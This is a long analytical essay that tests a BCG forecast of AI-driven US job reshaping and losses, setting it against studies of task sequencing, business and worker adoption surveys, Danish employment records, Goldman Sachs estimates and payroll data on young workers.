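The time it takes to check AI's work depends on the order of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row, with a person checking only the last result. A data scientist, for example, might let AI find the data, analyze it and draft the report, then check the report. If a person has to do a step in the middle, she needs to check the work AI did before that step and the work it does afterward.

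Suppose a job has ten equally long steps and AI can do six of them. A person has to check each group of consecutive AI steps, and each check takes 4% of the job's original working time. If the six steps are all consecutive, they need only one check, and people spend 44% as much time on the job as before. If they form five separate groups, the checks take 20% of the original time, and people spend 60% as much time as before. BCG would give both jobs a potential of 60%, but the employer could cut 56% of the workers in the first case and 40% in the second.

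The same logic can also increase losses. If a person does one step slightly better than AI, the employer may still give that step to AI to avoid interrupting the sequence. AI then does more of the job than you would expect from a task-by-task score.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use Claude. AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighboring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work where those steps were scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model put them in order. They got similar results with business processes that practitioners had documented. They studied which steps AI does and did not test how many workers lose their jobs.

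#### When workers can move to other tasks

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. Switching took over most of what telephone operators did, and demand for operators fell sharply. The expense tool takes over one small task, so economists can spend the time on research, and demand for them may even rise.

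Several of the same researchers tested this idea on US companies in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025). They used résumés and job postings from Revelio Labs to identify which tasks each company's AI could affect between 2010 and 2023. Companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so the researchers looked for a cause of adoption unrelated to a company's prospects. They used the universities each company had traditionally hired from, because some of these later produced far more AI graduates than others.

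An occupation's share of a company's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much values typically vary). The share rose by about 7.5% when the exposure was concentrated in fewer tasks, again by one standard deviation. BCG's formula uses the average but not the concentration. Concentration probably offsets the decline least in roles with a potential near 100%, where workers have few other tasks to move to.

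When they included faster growth at companies that adopted AI, Hampole and colleagues found that the best-paid, most exposed jobs had slightly increased their share of total employment. This is good evidence against converting exposure directly into job losses, but most of it predates generative AI. Older AI systems usually did one narrow thing, such as predicting demand, while a current agent can do many of the tasks in a role. Hampole and colleagues give a customer service chatbot as an example of technology that affects most of an occupation's tasks, which supports BCG's treatment of call centers.

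#### When one task affects the value of another

Gans and Goldfarb argue in *O-Ring Automation* that formulas like BCG's overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well makes the others more valuable. In their model, the value of a worker's output is the quality of every task multiplied together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the rest. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

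*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, gives a simple version in which quality is proportional to the time a worker spends. Suppose a job has five equal tasks and AI takes over three, doing them as well as the worker did. The worker can then spend 2.5 times as long on each of the other two, and the value of the output rises to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times its old level. It would still rise if the AI did each of its three tasks only 55% as well as the worker.

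That gain is unrealistically large, because few tasks get 2.5 times better when someone spends 2.5 times as long on them. More time may greatly improve a lawyer's strategy, but it doesn't improve the processing of a refund. And more valuable work protects jobs only if customers want more of it. The objection to BCG's formula based on complementary tasks is therefore strong for divergent roles, where demand can grow, but weaker for substituted roles, where BCG assumes it can't.

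The number of tasks in a job also matters. If AI does one of a job's twenty tasks, the company still needs someone for the other nineteen. If AI does the only task that kept a person there, the company saves the whole wage, so it has much more reason to pay for the technology. The newsletter's example is long-haul trucking, where other people often do the loading and logistics. Suppose driving takes up 80% of a trucker's time. BCG's formula would count 80% of the jobs as vulnerable if the role were substituted. That would understate the loss if a company with reliable driverless trucks gave the remaining 20% of the work to its depot staff and employed no drivers on those routes.

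#### Saved time that employers never collect

A global survey of 11,749 workers, published in June (BCG, 2026), suggests that a lot of the time AI saves doesn't lead to job cuts. Among white-collar employees without management duties, 74% used AI regularly, and 42% of those users said it saved them at least a full workday a week. If their estimates are right and they work five days a week, that is at least 6% of the group's working time (74% × 42% × 20%). But 66% said they got little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and more than half did not spend it on strategic work.

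An employer has to reorganize work to turn those hours into fewer jobs. Five colleagues who each save a day a week free up the equivalent of one full-time job, but the company can cut that job only if the other four can do the fifth person's remaining work.

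## Setting the dates

The dates are BCG's judgment of how quickly companies will adopt AI. Neither of BCG's two formulas involves time, so every step of the calculation would have been the same if BCG had written "ten years" instead of "five". Emerson and colleagues called the 10% to 15% a "point-in-time estimate" in the same sentence that placed it over the next four to five years.

Counted from publication in April 2026, they are:

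- **Reshaping:** between April 2028 and April 2029.
- **Eliminations, according to the method box:** between April 2030 and April 2031.
- **Eliminations, according to the main text:** April 2031, or perhaps later.

By early December 2026, between a fifth and a third of the time BCG allowed for reshaping had passed.

BCG's formula counts every job in the amplified, rebalanced and enabled segments, with no allowance for employers that are slow to adopt AI. For the reshaping estimate to come true as calculated, AI must materially change the work of every content marketer and lab technician in the country by 2029, including those whose employers have not yet bought AI tools.

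The two headline figures also describe different years, though the formula treats them as the same year. BCG leaves the vulnerable jobs out of the reshaped total, but most of them would still exist in 2029. A call center representative who loses her job in 2031 will probably spend the years before that working alongside the AI that replaces her. If AI had changed all the vulnerable jobs by 2029 and eliminated none, 66% of jobs would be reshaped, rather than 50% to 55%.

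### Why BCG expects assistance to come first

Suppose a bank buys software that suggests replies to its call center staff. They can start using it quickly, because they still deal with whatever the software gets wrong. If the bank wants AI to answer customers by itself, it has more to do:

- It must redesign the process, including which calls the AI takes and when it hands one over.
- It must write down tacit knowledge, meaning what experienced staff know but no manual contains, such as when to waive a fee for an angry customer.
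- It must keep some people for the calls AI can't resolve. BCG calls them an "escalation layer".
- It must connect the AI to old computer systems, such as the account database.
- It must find specialists to install all this. BCG named systems integrators, project managers and forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a client's business to adapt the AI to it, and said there were too few of them.

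These are good reasons to expect replacement to be slower, but they don't support an estimate of five years over three or eight. BCG's evidence for the order was its own experience with clients. BCG also compared adoption with automation potential by industry and found that financial and legal services had substantial potential but had yet to deploy AI at scale. This comparison shows that there was a gap in early 2026, but it doesn't show how fast companies will close it.

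Some of the obstacles may also shrink sooner than others. Much of the installation work is software engineering, which AI speeds up, so the shortage of specialists could ease fairly quickly. Unwritten knowledge will probably remain an obstacle for longer, because someone has to learn it from the people who have it and write it down.

An employer can stop hiring without taking any of these steps. BCG expected some companies to freeze hiring before AI had delivered results, and regarded this as temporary. But a freeze reduces the number of jobs while it lasts, so losses can begin before the software works well enough to justify them.

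### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau asks US businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, and whether they expect to in the next six months. Its sample has about 1.2 million businesses, and each gets the questions every 12 weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% responded during a special round with extra AI questions in the winter of 2025–26. That was still about 117,000 businesses, but they may differ from those that didn't respond.

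The latest figure for AI use is 25.0% of establishments, from a Goldman Sachs analysis reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, put it at about 18% at the end of 2025. Use has therefore grown by about 7 percentage points in a year.

The 28.2% of businesses that expect to use AI within six months almost certainly includes those already using it. Lichtenberg wrote "another 28.2%", which would put more than half of businesses on AI by mid-2027. He also reported that use was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier, so they had predicted 22.7%. In early May, 19.8% were already using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). If the 22.7% had come on top of those users, businesses would have predicted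 more than 42% and fallen far short. They now expect a rise of about 3 points.

Most businesses that use AI use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that in the winter round, 57% of them used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help with tasks, not to replace or create any. Among those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

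AI had reduced employment at only 2% of firms, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Such reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations. Once the researchers controlled for those two factors, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. This fits BCG's view that companies need to reorganize to replace workers with AI, but not to assist them with it. It is only a correlation, though, and a company determined to cut costs might reorganize and lay people off anyway.

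Other surveys also find that AI has had limited effects on companies' results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, no more than before. SIEPR cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

### Why the surveys disagree

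At the end of 2025, survey estimates of AI adoption in the US included 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%. Allen compared the surveys and concluded that the estimates probably differ mainly because the surveys count different things.

In a hypothetical economy of ten companies, nine have 10 employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 employees, and half of them use it. Then 10% of companies use AI, but 91% of workers are at a company that uses it, and 45.5% use it themselves. Real US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but have 27% of the workers, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% and have 56%.

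Company size, however, accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%. The Atlanta Fed, which also weights by employment, got 78%.

The rest probably comes from the questions and who answers them. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, and until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so some respondents may still leave out minor uses. About a tenth of respondents say they don't know. The Atlanta Fed asks senior executives, who should know more but may feel pressure to say their company uses AI. Its 78% also includes older kinds of AI, and the figure for large language models is 54%.

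| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau | Businesses, each counted once | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0% (late 2026) |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same kind of sample | The same | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Executives | The company uses any AI | 78% (November 2025) |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45% (May 2026) |
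| Gallup | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% (third quarter of 2026) |
| BCG | US white-collar staff who manage nobody | AI daily or several times a week | 62% (2026) |

BCG's estimate is about jobs, so surveys of workers are a better test of it than a count of businesses.

### How much workers use it

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of US workers. Each quarter, the researchers question about 5,000 adults online and weight the answers to match the population. Workers see the ten most important O\*NET tasks for their occupation and say which they do and which they regularly use generative AI for.

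In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job, up from about 31% in November 2024. If use keeps growing at that pace, it will pass 50% around the end of 2026 and 55% in mid-2027, well before BCG's date. The true share may already be higher, because people don't always notice AI built into other software.

Using AI is a much lower bar than having a reshaped job, though. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But no task has an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks have one above 50%. Although more people have started using AI, the average user spent no more hours a week on it at work in May 2026 than in late 2024.

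AI use varies a lot even within the same occupation. In about 40% of occupations, between 20% and 50% of workers use AI, so it may have changed one accountant's work completely and her colleague's not at all. BCG's formula can't represent this variation because it counts either all or none of the remaining jobs in a role as reshaped.

If BCG's task scores are like other exposure scores, they are also a poor guide to where adoption will come first. The scores that Bick and colleagues tested explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations. Clerical workers tend to use AI much less than their exposure suggests, perhaps because of privacy rules or weaker computer skills. In the study, 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks used AI, compared with 81% of computer programmers. A receptionist's job could still be at risk even if she never uses AI herself, because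 her employer could install an AI phone system.

People with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, and those who have one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for the others. Bick and colleagues think workers may need to make an effort to learn AI only once, after which trying it on another task is easy. If so, many of the people who started in 2025 and 2026 will use it for more tasks by 2028.

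Gallup found a similar difference between occasional and heavy use. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Daily use had doubled from the 8% that Allen cites for mid-2025.

### BCG's survey of workers

BCG's own survey appears to show that most jobs have already changed. BCG wrote in its June 2026 press release that 72% of respondents said AI had already "considerably" changed the skills their jobs call for. If that were true of US workers in general, BCG's forecast would have come true two years early.

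The footnote to that result in BCG's *Strategy Matters More Than Tools* (2026) describes the 72% differently, as respondents who report that AI "will significantly or moderately change" the skills their role needs. "Will" makes the answer a prediction, and "moderately" is weaker than "considerably". BCG did not publish the full questionnaire with the results, so it is unclear which wording respondents saw.

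The sample also differs greatly from the workforce in BCG's forecast. The 11,749 respondents came from 14 markets and worked at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. About two thirds were managers or leaders. Regular use among US staff who don't manage anyone was 62%, one of the three lowest rates of any market, compared with 74% overall. A survey like this leaves out most of the cooks, cleaners and drivers who make up much of BCG's limited-exposure segment, so its percentages should be much higher than those for all US jobs.

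AI agents matter more for replacement. The share of respondents who said their company had integrated agents into workflows rose from 13% to 30% in a year, and another 50% reported pilots or experiments. But the 30% is a share of the 9,923 respondents who use AI regularly, not all 11,749. If none of the others had agents at work, the overall share would be about 25%. The 13% came from a survey of over 10,600 workers in 11 countries, and BCG (2025) described those agents as "integrated broadly". The increase is probably real, but some of it may come from differences in the countries surveyed and the wording.

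The survey's best evidence on reshaping got less attention. The share of respondents who said their organization was redesigning whole workflows around AI rose from 50% in 2025 to 57% in 2026. Workflow redesign is much closer to what BCG means by a reshaped job than inventing new business models is. In its article on the survey, BCG (2026) wrote that the share of organizations using AI to do either one had nearly doubled, from 22% to 42%, but its slides give those numbers for inventing new business models alone.

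### What Danish employment records show

Surveys can't establish whether changes in work lead to different pay or fewer jobs. Denmark has unusually good data on this, because researchers can link workers' survey answers to official records of their earnings and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, customer support specialists, office clerks and teachers.

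Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for people who used AI chatbots and for similar people who didn't. The differences were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the release. The result held for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, ruled out effects above 1% and put the average time saved at 3%.

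Chatbots did change people's work. Where employers did nothing to promote them, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, and the share was roughly double where employers supported their use. Marketing staff wrote prompts and revised the results, lawyers drew up rules for using AI, and teachers tried to detect homework written by chatbots. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% still reported extra AI-related work. Most users (85%) spent at least some of their saved time on other tasks.

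This supports BCG's order of events, in which work changes before jobs are lost. It also suggests that reshaping was still limited in late 2024. In those highly exposed occupations, more than four fifths of users had no entirely new tasks, even at supportive workplaces. Those workers had chatbots, and companies began installing agents only later. The method compares users with non-users, so it would miss an effect that was equal in both groups.

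*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a later study by economists at Denmark's central bank, found that employment does eventually respond to AI. The study compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its earlier trend than employment at firms without AI. The gap had been 6% after two years, so it was still widening.

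The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time workers. They hired less but did not lay off more people. At adopting firms, employment was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7% below trend in other occupations. Wages did not change.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but their records end in December 2024. They also used workers' reports about chatbots in 11 occupations, while Bonin and colleagues used firms' reports of any AI. Because companies choose whether to adopt AI, the 2023 adopters may still have been heading for slower growth for some other reason.

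If the central bank's result holds up, some employers cut back within two or three years of adopting AI, which they could do by leaving jobs unfilled. That is sooner than BCG's account of slow replacement would suggest. Yet these firms employ too few people to have had much effect on total Danish employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said the small effect suggested that workers those firms would otherwise have hired had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). How soon 10% of all jobs could be lost therefore depends heavily on how many firms adopt AI, and when.

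### How to tell whether a job has been reshaped

BCG never said how much AI has to change a job for the change to count as material. In 2029, BCG could therefore call its forecast correct based on the share of workers using AI, while a critic could call it wrong because job descriptions hadn't changed.

A fair test needs a measure of how much a job has changed. BCG suggested one in its advice to executives, when it said that "task turnover" would show how fast a role can evolve. It gave no formula, but a simple one would compare the share of time a worker spends on each task before and after. Let *s* be a task's share of working time in 2026 and *s*′ its share in 2029. Then:

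Task turnover = ½ × Σ|*s*′ − *s*|

Task turnover is half the sum of the changes because the sum counts each hour that moves twice, once in the task it leaves and once in the task it joins. Suppose a claims clerk's data entry falls from 20% to 5% of her time, checking the AI's entries rises from zero to 10%, and negotiation rises from 25% to 30%. The changes add up to 30 points, so her task turnover is 15%.

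This measure would miss a translator who still translates all day but now corrects AI drafts instead of writing her own. The test should therefore count a task done with AI as different from the same task done without it. If she spends half her week correcting AI drafts, her turnover is 50%.

A reasonable threshold is actual change in 25% of working time, since BCG set its cutoff for enabled roles at 25% automation potential. By that standard, the translator's job has been reshaped and the claims clerk's has not.

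The researchers would also need to know whether AI caused the change. Jobs change for other reasons, such as when a law is amended or a colleague leaves, so they should compare workers in the same role at employers that use AI heavily and employers that barely use it. They should count individual jobs rather than whole roles, because adoption varies so much within an occupation.

No existing survey does all of this. Bick and colleagues record which tasks people use AI for, but not how many hours each takes, and they leave out tasks beyond the top ten. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about new tasks and had a comparison group, but only in Denmark and only until 2024.

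Daily use is a rough substitute for now, since AI is less likely to have changed a quarter of someone's work if they don't use it every day. If Gallup's figure keeps rising by the same number of points a year, about a third of employees will use AI daily in the spring of 2029, well short of BCG's 50% to 55%. If it keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will pass half by the end of 2028. BCG's date is plausible if reshaping means using AI regularly for part of the job, but looks early if it means a quarter of the work has changed.

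A better answer requires a baseline, recorded now, of how workers spend their hours. If researchers wait until 2029 to ask, they will have to rely on what workers remember about their jobs three years earlier.

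## Checking the estimate against employment data

If AI eliminates 16.5 to 25 million US jobs in the five years from April 2026, losses will average 275,000 to 412,000 a month. The current rate appears to be far lower. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists put AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, about one twenty-fifth of the lowest monthly average implied by BCG's estimate.

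Goldman's gross figure is a better comparison with BCG's than its net figure, which subtracts jobs that AI adds, because BCG leaves most of those out. In April, the bank estimated that AI had caused a gross loss of 25,000 jobs a month over the previous year, and that gains where AI helped workers had offset 9,000 of them (Curry, 2026, *AI Is Slashing 16,000 Jobs a Month in the US*).

| Measure | Jobs a month | What it counts |
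| --- | --- | --- |
| BCG's 10%, spread over five years | 275,000 | Mostly gross losses |
| BCG's 15%, spread over five years | 412,000 | Mostly gross losses |
| Goldman Sachs, April 2026 | 25,000 | Gross losses |
| Goldman Sachs, April 2026 | 16,000 | Net losses |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | 11,000 | Net losses |
| Layoffs blamed on AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 5,000 | Announced cuts only |

BCG's average pace of job losses is still 11 to 16 times the current pace on the gross measure. But BCG expects companies to use AI to assist workers first and to replace them later, which implies a low rate of losses in the first year rather than an even pace.

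If AI eliminated 25,000 jobs in April 2026 and the monthly number grew by the same percentage every month, it would have to double about every 11 months for the total to reach 16.5 million in five years. AI would then be eliminating only about 40,000 jobs a month by December 2026, and only 8% of the total losses would have happened by April 2028. In the last month, AI would eliminate about a million jobs. To reach the top of BCG's range, the monthly number would have to double about every 10 months.

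That would be a rapid increase. At the recent pace, the share of US businesses using AI would double in about two years. Job losses could grow faster than adoption if companies that already use AI move from assisting workers with it to replacing them, but many would have to do so within a few years to meet BCG's date. BCG's wording also allows the losses to take ten years, which would lower the average monthly loss to between 137,500 and 206,000 jobs.

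Goldman's estimates don't yet show any acceleration. The net drag fell from 16,000 jobs a month in April to 11,000 in June. This could mean that AI eliminated fewer jobs or that it created more, and only the first would be evidence against BCG's estimate. Two estimates are also too few to establish a trend.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reported in December. That is a little over 1% of the job losses at the low end of BCG's range. The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it misses jobs lost when employers don't replace people who leave.

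The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for announced cuts. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October they blamed it for 1,265, the lowest number of the year.

A few large companies can dominate a month's total of job cuts attributed to AI, and companies can change the reason they give for cuts, so the 97% fall over five months does not mean AI became that much less able to replace workers. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most common reason given for cuts in 2026.

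Companies have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI even when it isn't doing the work. A chief executive who hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. SIEPR notes that some layoffs seem to come from such overhiring, and others from a wish to free up cash for AI investments. In the second case, AI does lead to job losses, but because the company is cutting staff to pay for it. BCG's formula leaves out these losses because it counts only work that AI can take over.

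According to SIEPR, human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects are more visible in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Company announcements are a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated, though they can show that a company wants to be seen using AI.

### The November jobs report

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 4 December 2026 that US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The Bureau also cut its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs.

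The November jobs report is weak, but it provides little evidence for or against BCG's estimate. The change in payrolls is the number of jobs employers added minus the number they cut, for all reasons combined. Even if AI reduced employment by 11,000 that month, as Goldman's June estimate would suggest, payrolls would have grown by only 5,000 without it. Later revisions can also easily be larger than the reported drop of 6,000.

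AI is adding jobs in data center construction, which Ariane Curtis, an economist at Capital Economics, called a "bright spot" in the report, according to Lichtenberg. Contractors in nonresidential specialty trades, such as electrical work, added 8,800 jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment exposed to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June.

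That exceeds the 208,000 layoffs, but the two numbers can't simply be subtracted, because the layoff figure counts announcements and the jobs figure estimates growth above a trend. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off copywriter can't easily become an electrician. Still, BCG's figure leaves out job gains like these.

### Unemployment and hiring in exposed occupations

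Unemployment has risen slightly less among the workers whose tasks AI can do than among the workers least exposed to it. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were already eliminating jobs on a large scale, the rate should have risen most in the exposed occupations. The figures, which come from the government's monthly household survey, suggest that the whole labor market has weakened.

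SIEPR's comparison ranks occupations with the older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, so a newer index might produce a different gap. However, SIEPR also cites Massenkoff and McCrory's study, which is based on observed use of Claude, in support of the same conclusion. The comparison also leaves out unemployed graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation.

Job postings also show little effect. According to SIEPR, a March 2026 Federal Reserve note by Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber found no evidence that adopting AI had reduced companies' postings. This agrees with the New York Fed's work on postings and with the modest slowdown that Crane and Soto found among coders.

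Studies of companies that adopt AI have produced conflicting results on employment. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, SIEPR reports. The growth came from the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. Denmark's central bank found the opposite for small firms. Ramp's customers are not typical of US businesses, and fast-growing companies have more money for AI and more reason to hire, so the 10% probably overstates AI's effect on employment.

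In an older study, from October 2025, researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale measured how the mix of occupations across the whole economy had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI had been automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk, but the researchers found broad stability. However, their data end in the summer of 2025, before companies began using AI agents widely.

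Goldman's December analysis is less reassuring. Outside manufacturing, the bank found a statistically significant link between higher AI adoption in an industry and both weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. It sees AI holding back employment in customer service, graphic design, marketing and some technology jobs.

Marketing stands out because BCG counts no content marketers' jobs as vulnerable. The drag on marketing employment may come from roles that BCG classed differently, or from shrinking budgets. But if employers are cutting content marketers because of AI, BCG's count of vulnerable jobs is too low.

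### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Employers might respond to AI by paying less rather than cutting jobs. Edlich and Slok, the Apollo economists, found signs of this in data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on a measure of actual Claude use, and compared wage changes after 2023 in those occupations with wage changes in the others.

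Edlich and Slok reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. They probably mean that pay is about 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, because they put the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. The wording could also mean that wage growth slowed from, say, 2% a year to 1.87%, which would hardly matter.

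Relative to other occupations, pay fell by 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and by 24.3% among service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. The 24.3% drop seems too large for AI to have caused so soon, especially in service work. Something else probably also held down pay in those occupations, and it may have affected the overall 6.7% figure. Apollo is also an investment firm that may have an interest in how investors think AI affects companies' labor costs.

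*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records and found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. The data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, so they would not show a cut in bonuses.

BCG expected "downward wage pressure" on the jobs that remain in substituted roles. Apollo's result fits that description, except that it doesn't show the expected job losses. Lower pay could delay those losses, because employers save less by replacing lower-paid workers.

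### The payroll study of young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment is about people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies with over 26 million US workers. The paper's main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

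One study sorted occupations into five groups by their Eloundou exposure scores, then tracked employment by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three.

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If these occupations had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110, so the actual number was 19% lower. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave a gap of 15%.

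Older workers in the same occupations did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of widespread job loss.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs in exposed occupations fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed ones. Layoff counts would miss almost all of the drop in hiring. The Miami Herald cites a June survey by GMAC, an association of business schools, in which one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring.

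#### How large the effect is

The 19% applies only to workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Those occupations held about 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022. Employment in them fell by 11% instead of growing by 10%, a gap of 21 points, so the missing jobs equal about 12% of the age group's employment (57% × 21%). The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would amount to less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample after three and a half years, compared with BCG's 10% to 15%.

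#### Automation and assistance

The study is also a rare test of BCG's distinction between substitution and augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude use to measure, for each occupation, how often people hand work over to Claude and how often they work with it. They compared both measures with employment growth.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less where the automation measure was one standard deviation higher. Collaborative use had no significant link to their employment. For workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew by about 2 points more where collaborative use was higher.

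This supports BCG's decision to treat the two kinds of role differently. The usage logs help predict which occupations have hired fewer young people. But the effect of automation shrinks steadily with age and is close to zero above 40, which a single score for each role can't capture.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and helps workers who have learned from experience. BCG's fifth task criterion, that a task's rules can be found in documentation or precedents, describes much the same knowledge. This explanation has less support, because the link between codified knowledge and weak hiring is no longer significant once the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

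### Did AI cause the gap?

Critics have proposed several other causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that exposed occupations began to weaken months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too early for AI to be the cause. They attribute the decline to "the sharpest monetary policy tightening cycle in four decades". The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Google sells AI, but the economists' objection is reasonable, because few companies could have replaced anyone with the AI of 2022.

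Remote work is another possible explanation. New employees learn more slowly when their colleagues work from home, so companies may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

The August 2026 revision tests these explanations by adding controls. Each figure below is the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The first column uses firms with continuous records since 2018, and the second uses firms with continuous records since 2021.

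| What the researchers controlled for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work, from job postings | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote work in postings and degrees | −8.0 | −5.1 |

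Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result. Occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is hard to explain by higher rates.

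Remote work explains little in the ADP data either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer junior hires. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from online profiles and job postings.

Education is the most serious problem. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap by half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other. With all three controls, neither result is statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may have its effect through education, because it is good at what colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. But if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are the right ones.

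The pandemic also complicates the timing. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, then fell by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, so a return to pre-pandemic levels can't explain the whole decline.

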